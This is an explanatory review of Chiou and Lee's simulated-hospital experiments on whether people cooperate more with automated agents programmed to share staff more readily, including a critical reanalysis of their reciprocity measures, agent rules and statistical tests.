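# Chiou and Lee's microworld experiments on cooperation between people and automated agents

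## What were Chiou and Lee asking, and what game did they build?

Between about 2015 and 2019, Erin Chiou and John D. Lee ran a series of laboratory experiments to find out whether people cooperate more with an automated agent that cooperates more. Most earlier research on people and automation had asked whether people use a machine when it works well and overrule it when it does not. In Chiou and Lee's experiments, each participant managed a simulated hospital on a computer while the agent managed the hospital next door, and the two hospitals could pass staff back and forth.

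Chiou and Lee are engineers who study how people work with machines. John Lee is a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, and his university page lists research on trust in drones, ships, highly automated vehicles and deep space exploration. Chiou earned her doctorate at Wisconsin and now directs a laboratory at Arizona State University that builds simulated work environments. Her dissertation, *Human-Agent Cooperation to Support Resilience* (2016), which Lee supervised, gives the fullest account of the question and the game.

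### Supervisory control, reliance and compliance

The older research mostly concerned supervisory control, in which a person monitors automation and steps in when needed, much as a pilot does with an autopilot. The term goes back at least to a 1978 report by Sheridan and Verplank on remotely operated undersea machines. They defined it as an arrangement where the machine decides and acts by itself for short periods under restricted conditions, while a person watches from a distance and occasionally takes over or reprograms it.

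A person in this role can comply with the machine or rely on it. Compliance is acting when the automation signals that action is needed, as when a smoke alarm sounds and a family leaves the house. Reliance, in this narrow sense, is not acting while the automation signals no problem, as when the alarm stays silent and the family goes to bed without checking the kitchen.

Compliance makes sense if a fire is likely when the alarm sounds, so false alarms, such as those set off by burnt toast, should reduce it. Reliance makes sense if a fire is unlikely when the alarm is silent, so missed fires should reduce it. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), tested whether people keep the two separate. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers. In some blocks of trials, a red cue (target present) or a green cue (no target) came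 before each picture. The researchers measured how much each cue changed a student's readiness to report a target, compared with blocks without cues.

Compliance with red cues stayed about the same whether green cues were right 75 or 95 per cent of the time. Reliance on green cues, however, depended on how often red cues were right. Green cues were right 90 per cent of the time in the two relevant groups, but students relied on them only in the group whose red cues were right 95 per cent of the time. The group whose red cues were right 75 per cent of the time showed no reliance. So false alarms can also make people less willing to rely on the absence of an alarm. Compliance and reliance are distinct but not independent, and a later experiment, *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (2016), concluded that they do not reflect two types of trust.

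Lee had already done much to explain such behaviour. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and Katrina See reviewed research from several disciplines and defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance, their broad term for handing a task to the automation, is a behaviour. Trust guides reliance, but whether it leads to reliance also depends on the person's intentions and circumstances. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it because there is no time to switch it on or because switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

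The practical aim was calibration, meaning trust that matches what the machine can do. Lee and See described cases of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a faulty navigation system for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course and ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits.

### A reliable machine can be a poor partner

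Lee and See's definition assumes that the agent acts on the person's behalf. An autopilot, for example, has no goals separate from the pilot's. It can fail only by performing badly, so the pilot has to judge how well it performs. Chiou's argument starts from cases where this assumption is false. Trading algorithms already deal with human traders in financial markets, and self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. Neither side gives the other orders, and each has its own goals.

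Suppose the agent in the neighbouring hospital puts all its own patients in the right rooms with the right staff, promptly and without error, but keeps an idle nurse while the person next door turns patients away. The agent does well on reliability, the usual measure, but it is a poor partner. Chiou calls the quality it lacks collegiality, and expects it to matter more as machines move from subordinate roles to equal ones.

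Her second argument is that monitoring is a bad job for people. They grow complacent, their skills fade, and in dangerous work a failure may leave them too little time to step in. A person who shares the task with the machine as an equal at least stays engaged.

Groom and Nass argued in 2007 that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, and that people may therefore reject them as teammates. Chiou discusses their work and replies that a researcher can study how people and machines interact without settling what the machine understands. For example, a researcher can observe whether people give more staff to one program than to another, whatever they believe about the programs. This seems right, but it leaves open whether people are responding to the program as a partner or just as a useful source of nurses.

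The claim is also limited in scope, since Chiou left aside which tasks call for an equal partner and which for a supervisor. *Cooperation in Human-Agent Systems to Support Resilience* (Chiou and Lee, 2016), the journal article on the first two experiments, presents their approach as a complement to the supervisory view.

### Coordination and cooperation

Two parties coordinate when they manage how their tasks depend on each other. They cooperate, in Chiou's usage, when they give up some individual advantage for a shared goal. She illustrates the difference with two tables from game theory. The tables below follow hers but use invented payoffs. In each cell, hospital A's payoff comes first.

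In a case of pure coordination, the hospitals have to choose a door at which to hand over staff:

| | B picks the north door | B picks the south door |
|---|---|---|
| **A picks the north door** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A picks the south door** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both want to choose the same door, and neither cares which one. They can solve the problem with a phone call, and neither has a reason to lie.

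The other table is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each hospital decides whether to share its spare staff or keep them:

| | B shares | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A keeps** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B shares, A earns 5 by keeping and 3 by sharing. If B keeps, A earns 1 by keeping and 0 by sharing. Keeping earns A more in either case, and the same holds for B, so two hospitals that each follow their own interest end up with 1 apiece when they could have had 3. A phone call does not help, because each side gains by promising to share and then not doing it, so A has to trust B.

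When the game is repeated, sharing can earn more than keeping. If a partner shares in the first round and then copies the hospital's previous move, a hospital that always shares earns 30 over ten rounds. One that always keeps earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. Chiou draws on Axelrod and Hamilton, who found in 1981 that strategies like this partner's do well in long relationships. This is one reason to expect the agent's early behaviour to matter.

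### Resilience and spare capacity

Chiou and Lee were interested in cooperation because it might improve resilience, a system's ability to keep adapting when demands change unexpectedly. Engineers also use the word to mean returning to a previous state after a disruption, or withstanding a wide range of disturbances that the designers foresaw. Chiou follows the safety researcher David Woods in reserving it for continued adaptation to events the plan didn't cover.

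What makes such adaptation possible is a margin of maneuver: the spare staff and possible actions that let a unit absorb unexpected demand. A ward with every nurse occupied runs efficiently until one more patient arrives. Stephens, Woods and colleagues (2011) studied how an emergency department dealt with the other units of its hospital, and they identified three kinds of strategy for protecting this margin:

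- A defensive strategy enlarges one unit's margin at another's expense, for example by borrowing staff ahead of an expected rush without asking whether the lender can spare them.
- An autonomous strategy keeps to the unit's own work and cuts down dealings with others, because sharing seems to cost more than it brings.
- A cooperative strategy creates a common pool from which both units can draw.

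An autonomous unit is not necessarily selfish. A busy scheduler has little time or attention for finding out what the neighbour needs, so a participant in the experiments who never contacts the agent may be unwilling to cooperate or may be overloaded.

These ideas come from resilience engineering, which had few ways to quantify them. A game that records every transfer of a nurse offered a way to do so.

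### Why a simulated hospital

A microworld is a simplified computer simulation of a changing task, more realistic than a standard laboratory task and more controlled than a field study. Chiou argues for using one mostly by pointing out problems with the alternatives. In a real hospital, too many things change at once to tell why a nurse manager refused a request. Observers get in the way, video takes a long time to code, and questionnaires collect people's considered views, which can differ from how they respond to a machine in the moment. In a one-shot laboratory game like the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, effects don't build up over time, so no queue grows and no earlier refusal leaves anyone short of staff.

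The microworld also let Chiou and Lee program the agent to be more or less generous and observe how people responded. They could not fully control the agent's behavior, because an agent that has just lent out its nurses has fewer to lend next time. Even a programmed agent therefore behaves differently with different people. Using this method also means assuming that the simulation keeps the essential features of real decisions, which the simulation itself cannot confirm.

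### The rules

The participant's screen showed six hospital rooms, the available staff and a waiting room. In the experiments published in 2016, each hospital began a trial with three nurses, two doctors, two surgeons and one waiting patient. Patients came in two types, in random order and with equal probability. Type A needed a doctor and a nurse, and type B needed a surgeon and a nurse. The participant put a patient and the right staff in a free room, where treatment started automatically and lasted 60 seconds. The participant then had to click a button to free the room and the staff. The waiting room held six patients, and the hospital turned away anyone who arrived when it was full.

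A trial lasted eight minutes, in five intervals of 96 seconds. The tempo, meaning the rate at which patients arrived, changed from one interval to the next:

| Tempo | Patients arriving in 96 seconds |
|---|---|
| Slow | 2 |
| Medium | 5 |
| Fast | 8 |

Some participants had the order medium, slow, medium, fast, medium, and others had medium, fast, medium, slow, medium. The agent's hospital always had the opposite order, so one hospital's busy period coincided with the other's quiet one. Chiou and Lee designed it this way so that there would be an obvious solution, and any failure to reach it would point to a failure to share in time.

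The researchers did not tell participants how the agent behaved or that the tempo would change. Participants could count the patients in their own waiting room, but for the agent's they saw only a colour: green for one or two patients, yellow for three or four, red for five or six. The researchers told them to "treat as many patients as possible". If a participant asked whether that included cooperating with the agent, the researcher repeated the goal and let the participant decide how to pursue it. After each trial, a bar chart showed the patients treated in both hospitals, with the participant's share in a darker shade.

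In the 2016 experiments, one side had to ask and the other had to accept to move staff between them. In a later version, each side gave staff without being asked. The later version had a new screen layout but kept the six rooms, the two patient types, the 60-second treatments and the opposite tempos. Both versions paired participants with either a high-cooperation or a low-cooperation agent, which differed in how readily they shared and how much they considered the participant's needs.

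### What a borrowed nurse is worth

Every patient needs a nurse for 60 seconds, so in a 96-second interval one nurse can treat at most 96 ÷ 60 = 1.6 patients, and three nurses can treat 4.8. This calculation ignores the time it takes to assign patients and collect staff, and it allows fractions of a patient. Three nurses are slightly too few for the five patients who arrive at medium tempo and far too few for the eight who arrive in a fast interval. The neighbour receives only two patients in that interval, so its three nurses could treat more than twice that number. Together the six nurses could treat 9.6 of the ten new patients.

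| Nurses lent by the quiet hospital | Busy hospital treats | Quiet hospital treats | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 6.4 | 2.0 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 1.6 | 9.6 |

The quiet hospital can lend one nurse without treating fewer patients during the interval. If it lends a second, it treats 0.4 fewer patients and the busy hospital treats 1.6 more. Lending all three would be a mistake, because the busy hospital has no use for a sixth nurse and the quiet one could then treat nobody. The busy hospital also has to borrow at least one specialist, because five nurses can work at the same time only with five doctors or surgeons, and each hospital starts with four. Three type A patients in a row are enough to leave any hospital short of a doctor while its surgeons are idle.

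On these figures, the game is much milder than a prisoner's dilemma. Chiou says she and Lee arranged the demand to keep conflict between the hospitals small. The risk to the lender comes later, because staff stay where they are until someone sends them back, and a medium interval follows every slow one. In that medium interval, a hospital still missing a nurse it lent can treat only 3.2 of five new patients. A participant who shares mainly gives up a reserve, with no assurance that the agent will return it.

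The waiting room reduces the effect of sharing on the final score, because up to six patients whom a hospital cannot treat during a rush can wait until its nurses catch up. If one models the patients as a steady flow and counts the one already waiting at the start, a hospital that never shares could treat 24 patients in a trial when its rush comes early and 22.4 when it comes late, or 46.4 for the pair. Six nurses who were never idle could treat 48. Sharing nurses would therefore add at most 1.6 patients, or about 3 per cent, although shortages of particular specialists leave room for somewhat more. Joint performance, the number of patients treated in both hospitals together, is so little affected by sharing that the number of staff exchanged is a more direct measure of cooperation.

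## Do people cooperate more with a more cooperative agent?

In the two experiments that Chiou and Lee published in 2016, participants lent staff more readily to the agent that shared more, and the two hospitals together treated slightly more patients. The reason is harder to establish, because an agent that shares more may make people want to help it, but it also leaves them with more nurses to lend.

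Chiou's dissertation adapts the 2016 article and adds analyses. For each experiment, the researchers recruited 36 participants near a Midwestern university and paid them ten dollars for an hour. After two short practice trials, each person played four full trials. Half of them played two with the high-cooperation agent and then two with the low-cooperation agent, and the other half played in the opposite order. The participant's quiet period came before the rush in Experiment 1 and after it in Experiment 2. Chiou and Lee predicted that people would reciprocate the agent's level of cooperation, and that this effect would be stronger in Experiment 2, where people were under pressure when they first dealt with the agent.

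### How each agent handled a request

Chiou calls the game's system of request and acceptance negotiated exchange. When a participant asked for someone the agent had free, the agent's answer depended on its own waiting room:

| Patients waiting in the agent's hospital | High-cooperation agent accepts | Low-cooperation agent accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | 100% | 50% |
| 3 or 4 | 75% | 25% |
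| 5 or 6 | 50% | 0% |

Suppose a participant has no free nurse during a rush, while the agent has one idle nurse and four patients waiting. The participant clicks to request a nurse and gets an immediate answer. The high-cooperation agent lends the nurse 75% of the time, and the low-cooperation agent 25% of the time. If five patients were waiting, the high-cooperation agent would lend the nurse half the time and the low-cooperation agent never would.

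Now suppose the agent needs a nurse, but all the participant's nurses are busy with patients. The high-cooperation agent checks whether the participant has a free nurse, finds none and does not ask. The low-cooperation agent checks only its own need, so it asks anyway. A message then covers the participant's controls until the participant answers, even though there is no nurse to send. If the participant had an idle nurse, both agents would ask in the same words.

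Chiou describes the low-cooperation agent as cooperating at a lower level, and it does not try to collect all the staff and keep them. The two agents differ both in how often they lend and in whether they check before asking. Because these differences always occurred together, the experiments cannot show which of them changed people's behaviour.

### Experiment 1: the quiet period first

To measure willingness to share, Chiou counted only valid requests, meaning requests for staff that the other hospital had at that moment. This removes the low-cooperation agent's impossible demands from the comparison. The average acceptance rates per trial in Experiment 1 were:

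| | With the high-cooperation agent | With the low-cooperation agent |
|---|---|---|
| Participant accepted | 35.8% | 23% |
| Agent accepted | 54% | 28% |

Participants were more generous to the more generous agent, but they did not match its generosity. Chiou divided the participant's acceptance rate by the agent's in each trial. The ratio averaged 71 per cent with the high-cooperation agent and 95 per cent with the low-cooperation agent. The higher ratio is mostly a result of both sides accepting very little, rather than a sign of near-perfect fairness.

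Participants varied a great deal. The standard deviations of their two rates were 18.8 and 12.8 percentage points, about as large as the 12.8-point gap between the averages. Chiou's main statistical test on acceptances pools the participants' acceptances with the agents' own. The difference between conditions was large relative to the remaining variation (F(1,34) = 37.67, p < 0.01), so chance is an unlikely explanation. But Chiou and Lee had programmed one agent to accept more than the other, so the pooled difference would have appeared even if participants had treated the two agents identically.

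Participants also made more requests to the low-cooperation agent. Chiou interprets this as a sign that they kept dealing with an unhelpful neighbour instead of focusing only on their own hospital, and that they were copying the agent's habit of asking often. A simpler explanation is that they had to ask the low-cooperation agent more often to get the same help. If each request has an independent chance of success, getting a nurse from a hospital with three or four patients waiting takes an average of 1.3 requests to the high-cooperation agent (1 ÷ 0.75) and four to the low-cooperation agent (1 ÷ 0.25).

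Joint performance was higher with the high-cooperation agent (F(1,34) = 7.37, p = 0.01), but the difference was small. One hospital often used staff that the other did not. The low-cooperation agent treated more patients in its own hospital, which made up for much of what the participant lost.

One result looks more like a reaction to the agent's character. There were more acceptances with the high-cooperation agent when the participant had worked with the low-cooperation agent first (F(1,34) = 4.31, p = 0.05). The high-cooperation agent followed the same rules in both orders, so perhaps it exceeded expectations that the first agent had lowered. Chiou considers this explanation, and also that people may have become better at timing their requests for when the agent had staff to spare. She found no improvement in performance across trials, which is some evidence against the practice explanation.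 But the result is only just significant, and the test again includes the agents' acceptances.

### Experiment 2: the rush first

When the fast interval of patient arrivals came early, participants were slow to ask for help. Their requests peaked towards the end of the first half of the trial, when that interval was over or nearly over. In Experiment 1, requests had peaked during the fast interval.

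Because of the delay, patients piled up in participants' waiting rooms, and participants were still using their staff, including any they had borrowed, when the agent's own rush began. The agent ran short sooner than in Experiment 1 and sent many more requests, especially when it was the low-cooperation agent. Chiou describes this as a failure to maintain the hospital's spare capacity, or "margin of maneuver."

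She attributes the delay to cognitive tunnelling, a narrowing of attention when demand suddenly rises. Participants concentrated on putting patients in rooms and neglected the staff next door. She also notes that the agent's early requests in Experiment 1 might have served as an example. They might also have had a more direct effect, because a participant who had already lent out a nurse would feel the shortage sooner when the rush came.

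Every trial in Experiment 2 followed the same tempo, so by the second trial participants could have expected the rush and borrowed early. Chiou leaves open why they didn't, and suggests that people with real experience of such work might do better.

Despite the pressure, participants accepted more requests than the agents did (F(1,34) = 15.97, p < 0.01), the reverse of Experiment 1, although the agents also made requests far more often. In a later chapter of the dissertation, which analyzes participants separately from the agents, participants gave more staff to the high-cooperation agent (F(1,34) = 9.21, p < 0.01). This is better evidence about people than any of the pooled tests. Joint performance was again higher with the high-cooperation agent (F(1,34) = 12.24, p < 0.01).

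The results only partly supported the prediction that early pressure would strengthen the agent's effect. Chiou concludes that the two tempo orders were different games, not just the same game in reverse, so a difference between the experiments does not necessarily come from people's first impression of the agent.

### Asking for help and agreeing to give it

Chiou suggests that cooperation has two dimensions, because requests came late while acceptances stayed steady. Proactive cooperation means starting an exchange, which in this game meant asking for staff. Responsive cooperation means answering the other side's request. A busy person may stop initiating exchanges but continue to answer requests.

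Asking for a nurse counts as cooperation here, even though the person who asks gives nothing up. Neither agent offered staff in these experiments, so an idle nurse at one hospital stayed idle until the other hospital asked for her. A participant who never asked therefore lowered the joint total, even if they were willing to lend.

The interface may partly explain the difference between asking for help and responding to requests. To ask for help, participants had to remember the neighbour, open a menu and choose a type of staff. The agent's requests appeared automatically and blocked the controls until the participant responded. People who ignored the menu but answered the requests may have been reacting to the prompt more than showing two kinds of cooperation. Either way, if a system relies on people under pressure to ask for help, that help may come too late.

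Chiou offers another sign that participants in Experiment 2 kept to themselves. The participant's own score explained 66 per cent of the variation in the joint score, compared with 11 per cent in Experiment 1. This is weak support, because the participant's score is one of the two numbers that make up the joint score. A change in tempo order could change these percentages by altering how much each hospital's score varies, even if people cooperated just as much.

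### Did participants reciprocate?

Chiou measures reciprocity over a whole trial:

reciprocity = (staff given − staff received) ÷ staff received

A participant who receives five staff and gives four has a reciprocity of (4 − 5) ÷ 5, or −20 per cent. One who receives two and gives two scores zero. On this measure the second participant reciprocated more, despite giving half as many staff. The averages were:

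| | High-cooperation agent | Low-cooperation agent |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (rush last) | −18.7% | +9.6% |
| Experiment 2 (rush first) | +35.6% | +37.8% |

In Experiment 1, participants gave the high-cooperation agent fewer staff than they received from it, and on average gave the low-cooperation agent more than they received. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people reciprocated the agent's cooperation. Chiou points out that the high-cooperation agent was harder to match because it gave more. She calls the reciprocity result inconclusive and bases her argument on the acceptances.

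Another problem with the formula is that the score depends heavily on where the staff are when the trial ends. Nobody joins or leaves the two hospitals during a trial, so staff given minus staff received is the number of staff a hospital has lost since the start. Each hospital starts with seven, so a participant who finishes with eight must have a negative score, and one who finishes with six must have a positive score. In Experiment 1 the participant's rush came last, which tended to draw staff into the participant's hospital, whereas in Experiment 2 the agent's rush came last and tended to draw staff toward the agent's. This could explain why scores were so much higher in Experiment 2, even if people's sense of obligation was the same.

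The order of events also changes what a positive score means. In Experiment 1 the agent had its rush first, so the participant would often be the first to lend. If a participant lent three nurses early on and got only two back, the score would be (3 − 2) ÷ 2, or +50 per cent. The score would be positive because the agent failed to return a favour, rather than because the participant returned one.

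Averaging adds a further distortion, because scores cannot fall below −100 per cent but have no upper limit. If one participant receives four staff and gives two, and another receives one and gives three, their scores are −50 and +200 per cent. The average is +75 per cent, even though together they gave five staff and received five. This distortion is likely to be greatest with the low-cooperation agent, which lent so few staff that one extra nurse could change a score greatly.

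Even a perfect count would not show why people gave. In *Implications of Game Triads for Observations of Trust and Reciprocity* (2000), the economist James Cox argued that returning something of value does not prove reciprocity, because the person might have given it anyway. His example was a game in which one player can send money to a stranger, the experimenter triples it, and the stranger can send some back. Cox compared this with a version in which the second player received the same amounts but the first player had made no choice, so there was no kindness to repay. In that version, 13 of 32 people still gave money to the other player, according to EconPort's *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, a summary of Cox's 2004 article. People returned more when their partner had chosen to send the money, and Cox counted only that difference as reciprocity.

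The difference may not be reliable. *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity* (Drucker, Horn and colleagues, 2026) repeated the design online with participants in the United States. People who received the money automatically did not send back significantly less than people whose partners had chosen to send it.

Chiou cites Cox's 2004 article for her measure, but her experiments did not include a comparison like his. A participant who just wanted the high joint total that the instructions and charts encouraged would lend an idle nurse whether or not the agent had ever been cooperative.

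### What the agent's program changed directly

Every participant worked with both agents, and Chiou and Lee balanced the order, so the difference between the agents' programs very probably caused the difference in results. But the programs could have affected the results without changing anyone's willingness to cooperate.

A higher joint score with the high-cooperation agent shows that its program helped the pair, but it is poor evidence that the program made people more cooperative. During a participant's rush, borrowing one nurse from the quiet hospital next door is enough to raise the number of patients treated. When two patients are waiting, the high-cooperation agent always lends a nurse on the first request, while the low-cooperation agent does so half the time. The high-cooperation agent will therefore tend to raise the joint score even if the participant behaves the same way with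 both agents.

The number of staff people lend can rise in a similar way. For example, two participants in Experiment 2 might both keep two nurses in a quiet interval and lend the rest on request. If one borrowed three nurses from the high-cooperation agent during the rush and now has six, that participant can lend four. If the other borrowed only one from the low-cooperation agent and now has four, that participant can lend two. The first lends twice as many nurses even though their attitudes are identical. This could account for some or all of the difference in staff given in Experiment 2.

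This explanation is less convincing for Experiment 1, where participants accepted most of the agent's requests in the quiet period, before their own rush gave them much reason to borrow. The acceptance rates there have a different weakness. An agent that asks repeatedly for the same idle nurse can be refused several times before it gets her, and each refusal lowers the participant's rate. Counting only valid requests does not solve this, because the nurse was available every time. Nor does it remove the effect of the impossible requests, since a busy participant who has dismissed several of them might start refusing by habit.

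Neither explanation fits both experiments well, so it is plausible that people did adjust to the agent they had. They could have done so out of caution, without any feeling about the agent. A nurse lent to the low-cooperation agent is harder to get back, so a sensible person would lend it fewer nurses.

Chiou acknowledges that the agents' behaviour depended partly on the participant's. For example, a participant who left staff idle gave the high-cooperation agent more occasions to ask. She replies that she and Lee set out to study this mutual dependence, because each side's decisions depend on the other's in shared work, and most experiments avoid the problem by removing the dependence. She later adds that real cooperation usually mixes the practical value of help with its value as a signal, and that separating them is often undesirable. She also accepts that her experiments do not show how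 much of the cooperation was social and how much came from the task.

The reply defends the experiments well as tests of a whole system, because a designer choosing between the two programs needs to know how each one performs alongside a person, including all the indirect effects. The reply does not support the narrower claim that people cooperate more because they recognise a cooperative partner. To test that claim, an experiment would have to give participants the same number of available staff and the same requests, and vary only the agent's apparent willingness to share.

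## Does it help to give staff without being asked?

In Chiou's next experiment, each hospital could send staff to the other without being asked. The two hospitals exchanged more staff than in the earlier game, and together they treated about three more patients per trial. But Chiou had also redesigned the screen and sped up the agents, so the improvement may have had little to do with unrequested giving.

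The idea came from Experiment 2, where participants hit by an early rush asked for help too late. Chiou reasoned that if the neighbouring agent sent staff without being asked, a busy person would not have to remember to ask. After the rush, that person would have time to check on the agent and send it staff in return. She describes the experiment in detail in her dissertation, and Chiou, Lee and Su (2019) later published it in *Computers in Human Behavior* as *Negotiated and reciprocal exchange structures in human-agent cooperation*.

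### Why unrequested help might build trust

Chiou also expected unrequested help to mean more to people, an idea she took from the sociologist Linda Molm. In Molm's research, a negotiated exchange is a binding agreement that benefits both sides, like the sale of a used car. In a reciprocal exchange, one person helps another, such as a colleague with a technical problem, without knowing whether the favor will be returned. The helper takes a risk, which gives the colleague a chance to prove trustworthy.

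Molm, Takahashi and Peterson (2000), in *Risk and trust in social exchange*, compared the two forms in the laboratory and found that reciprocal exchange produced stronger trust and emotional commitment to the partner. In reciprocal exchange, signs that the partner was trustworthy also had more effect on trust, so Chiou expected the difference between her two agents to matter more in the new game. In a review of this research, *Power, Trust, and Fairness*, Molm (2003) adds that people in reciprocal exchanges saw their partners as fairer.

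One explanation is that bargaining draws attention to conflict. People can see at once who got the better deal from a negotiated price, whereas favours traded over months are hard to add up. *Conflict and Fairness in Social Exchange* (2006) describes a test of this with 40 students and computer-simulated partners. As the researchers made reciprocal exchange more like bargaining, the students saw more conflict and less fairness. By contrast, the sociologist Edward Lawler had predicted that people who keep reaching agreements should grow more attached to each other, because each agreement is a joint achievement.

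Neither theory fits Chiou's first game well. When a participant accepted a request, the agent got a nurse and the participant got nothing, not even a promise that the nurse would be returned. The participant was therefore already taking the kind of risk that Molm associates with reciprocal exchange. The new game removed the requests but barely made lending riskier, so Molm's findings are a weak reason to expect more trust in the new game. Chiou could not directly check whether trust was higher, because she measured participants' general readiness to trust before they played but not their trust in the agent afterwards.

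### How the new agents gave

Fifty people took part, 25 with each agent, and each played two trials. Everyone had the rush first and the quiet period second, so they saw how the agent behaved before it was their turn to give staff. They could neither ask for staff nor refuse them. Each time the agent gave them a staff member, a message appeared and they had to click "OK" before going on.

Both agents considered giving when the participant had no spare staff of at least one type. They then followed different rules:

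| | High-cooperation agent | Low-cooperation agent |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it gives | Someone of the type the participant lacks | Any spare member of staff, at random |
| Chance of giving with 2 or fewer patients waiting | 100% | 50% |
| With 3 or 4 waiting | 75% | 25% |
| With 5 or 6 waiting | 50% | 0% |

Suppose the participant has run out of doctors, and the agent has one patient waiting and one spare surgeon. The high-cooperation agent sends nobody, because a surgeon would not help. The low-cooperation agent sends the surgeon half the time.

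In pilot tests, an earlier version of the low-cooperation agent did not check the participant's staff and gave people too many nurses, doctors and surgeons. The later version did check, but it still had more occasions to give than the high-cooperation agent, which could act only when it had the right type to spare. This offset its lower chance of giving, so the two agents gave about the same number of staff. They differed mainly in whether the staff they gave were useful, whereas the agents in the earlier experiments had differed mainly in how much they shared.

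### Half-filled rooms

Participants often confused the agents by putting a patient in a room before they had all the staff needed for treatment. For example, if both doctors were busy with type A patients, each with a nurse, and another type A patient was waiting, the participant might put this patient in a free room with the third nurse and wait for a doctor. Chiou suggests that clearing the waiting room made the task feel more manageable.

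The third nurse is now idle, but the game no longer counts her as spare, so the participant appears to be short of nurses as well as doctors. The high-cooperation agent might send a nurse, who is useful only if a type B patient is also waiting. The low-cooperation agent might send a surgeon, although the participant already has two idle surgeons. The agents filled a room only when they had everyone they needed, so they never gave this false impression.

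Half-filled rooms led both agents to give more staff, especially the low-cooperation agent, which could respond to any shortage with any spare person. Chiou counted a gift as immediately useful if the recipient used that person in the next complete assignment. The high-cooperation agent gave a larger number of useful staff (F(1,48) = 5.09, p = 0.03). The share of its gifts that were useful was not reliably higher over the whole trial (p = 0.16), but the agent had an advantage during the participant's rush, when help mattered most.

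This advantage did not lead to more patients treated. Joint performance was almost the same with the two agents (F(1,48) = 0.06, p = 0.81). Participants also gave the two agents similar numbers of staff overall (F(1,48) = 0.19, p = 0.67), but with the high-cooperation agent they gave fewer staff during their own rush and more during the agent's. Chiou regards this timing as the better form of cooperation, and it is her main evidence that the agent's behaviour still affected participants' behaviour.

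Participants had time to give staff and timed their gifts better, but they did not work out which staff the agent needed. The high-cooperation agent could not immediately use many of the staff they sent during its rush, and the useful share of participants' gifts did not differ reliably between the agents (p = 0.21).

### Returning what nobody wanted

Over a whole trial, participants gave the high-cooperation agent about 5 to 6 per cent more staff than they received from it. They gave the low-cooperation agent about 13 to 18 per cent more than they received (F(1,48) = 8.31, p = 0.01). By Chiou's measure, people reciprocated more with the low-cooperation agent.

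Chiou's explanation is that people responded to unwanted staff by sending staff back, often during their own rush, when they should have kept them. She suggests that some participants were trying to communicate by doing this. A participant who could not refuse a surgeon or ask for a nurse could still return the surgeon. One participant called it "a burden" to deal with someone "when you can't communicate with them."

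This explains the heavy traffic during the rush but not the higher reciprocity. Someone who receives ten staff and gives twelve has given 20 per cent more than they received. If that person also receives five unwanted surgeons and returns all five, the totals become 15 and 17, and the figure falls to 13 per cent. Returning staff one for one therefore lowers a positive score, so the surplus has to come from staff who went to the agent and stayed there.

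The agents' rules offer a simpler explanation. The agent was busy when the participant was quiet, so its waiting room tended to fill up then. With five or six patients waiting, the low-cooperation agent never gave staff away, while the high-cooperation agent still did so half the time. Staff sent to the low-cooperation agent late in the trial were therefore more likely to stay there, even if participants felt no more obliged to it.

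The difference is also small when counted in staff. A participant who received 17 staff would end the trial with one fewer than at the start if they scored 6 per cent, and three fewer if they scored 18 per cent.

Returning staff during a rush was not always a mistake. Sending back a nurse could leave patients waiting, but returning a third idle surgeon took only a few clicks, and the agent might have been able to use her.

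### Why restraint went unnoticed

After the trials, the researchers asked participants what they thought of the neighbouring agent. About 19 gave answers that Chiou grouped as "uncooperative giving." One person with the high-cooperation agent thought it had "the same thinking as me," sending staff when it was not busy and returning those it did not want. Another with the same agent said, "I often felt like I was giving the agent resources it did not need." A participant with the low-cooperation agent also described it as similar to themselves.

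Chiou concludes that people did not notice how considerate the high-cooperation agent was. This is plausible, because much of that consideration consisted of not sending staff. A message appeared on the screen when the agent sent a nurse, but not when it held back a surgeon who would have been no use. People could see the staff the low-cooperation agent sent, whether or not they were useful.

The experiment also gave people little chance to notice the difference, since each participant played with only one agent. Someone who had never been repeatedly sent surgeons they didn't want had no reason to appreciate an agent that held back. Having everyone play with both agents, as in the 2016 experiments, would have been a better way to find out whether people recognise restraint.

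About 13 participants commented on the agent's ability. One put their own patients first even when the agent's waiting room was red, because they doubted the agent would use extra staff correctly. Chiou had argued that a reliable machine can still be a poor partner. This participant's answer suggests that people may also withhold help from a generous partner if they doubt its competence.

### Is giving better than asking?

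To compare the two forms of exchange, Chiou set the new results against the first two trials of Experiment 2, which had the same order of rush and quiet period. The mean joint score rose from 32.61 to 35.97 patients, but several other things had changed as well:

| | Asking for staff | Giving staff |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 36 | 50 |
| Steps to assign one patient or staff member | 3 | 2 |
| Agent's delay before assigning | 8 seconds | 4 seconds |
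| Agent's delay when collecting staff | 2 seconds | 1 second |
| Mean joint score | 32.61 | 35.97 |

The shorter delays could have raised the score considerably. If the earlier agent assigned the patient, the nurse and the specialist one at a time, each patient took it 26 seconds (3 × 8 + 2). It could then handle at most 18 patients in an eight-minute trial, however many staff it had. At the later pace, each patient would take 13 seconds (3 × 4 + 1), raising the limit to 36. A faster agent also has more opportunities to give staff away.

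The new screen also made the participants' job easier. Assigning a patient, a nurse and a specialist took six steps instead of nine, which would probably let participants treat more patients whether or not the neighbour helped.

The statistical test has a separate flaw. Chiou reports t(122.28) = −7.38. The number in brackets is the degrees of freedom, roughly the amount of independent information behind the estimate. A comparison of 86 people allows at most 84 degrees of freedom. The reported figure matches a test on 172 trial scores, two for each person. Two scores from the same person tend to be alike, so treating them as independent overstates the evidence.

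The difference would remain after correcting this. Even in the worst case, where each person's second score adds no information, the same means and standard deviations would give a t of about 5.2 in absolute value, far larger than chance would normally produce. The scores very probably did rise, but it is hard to say why.

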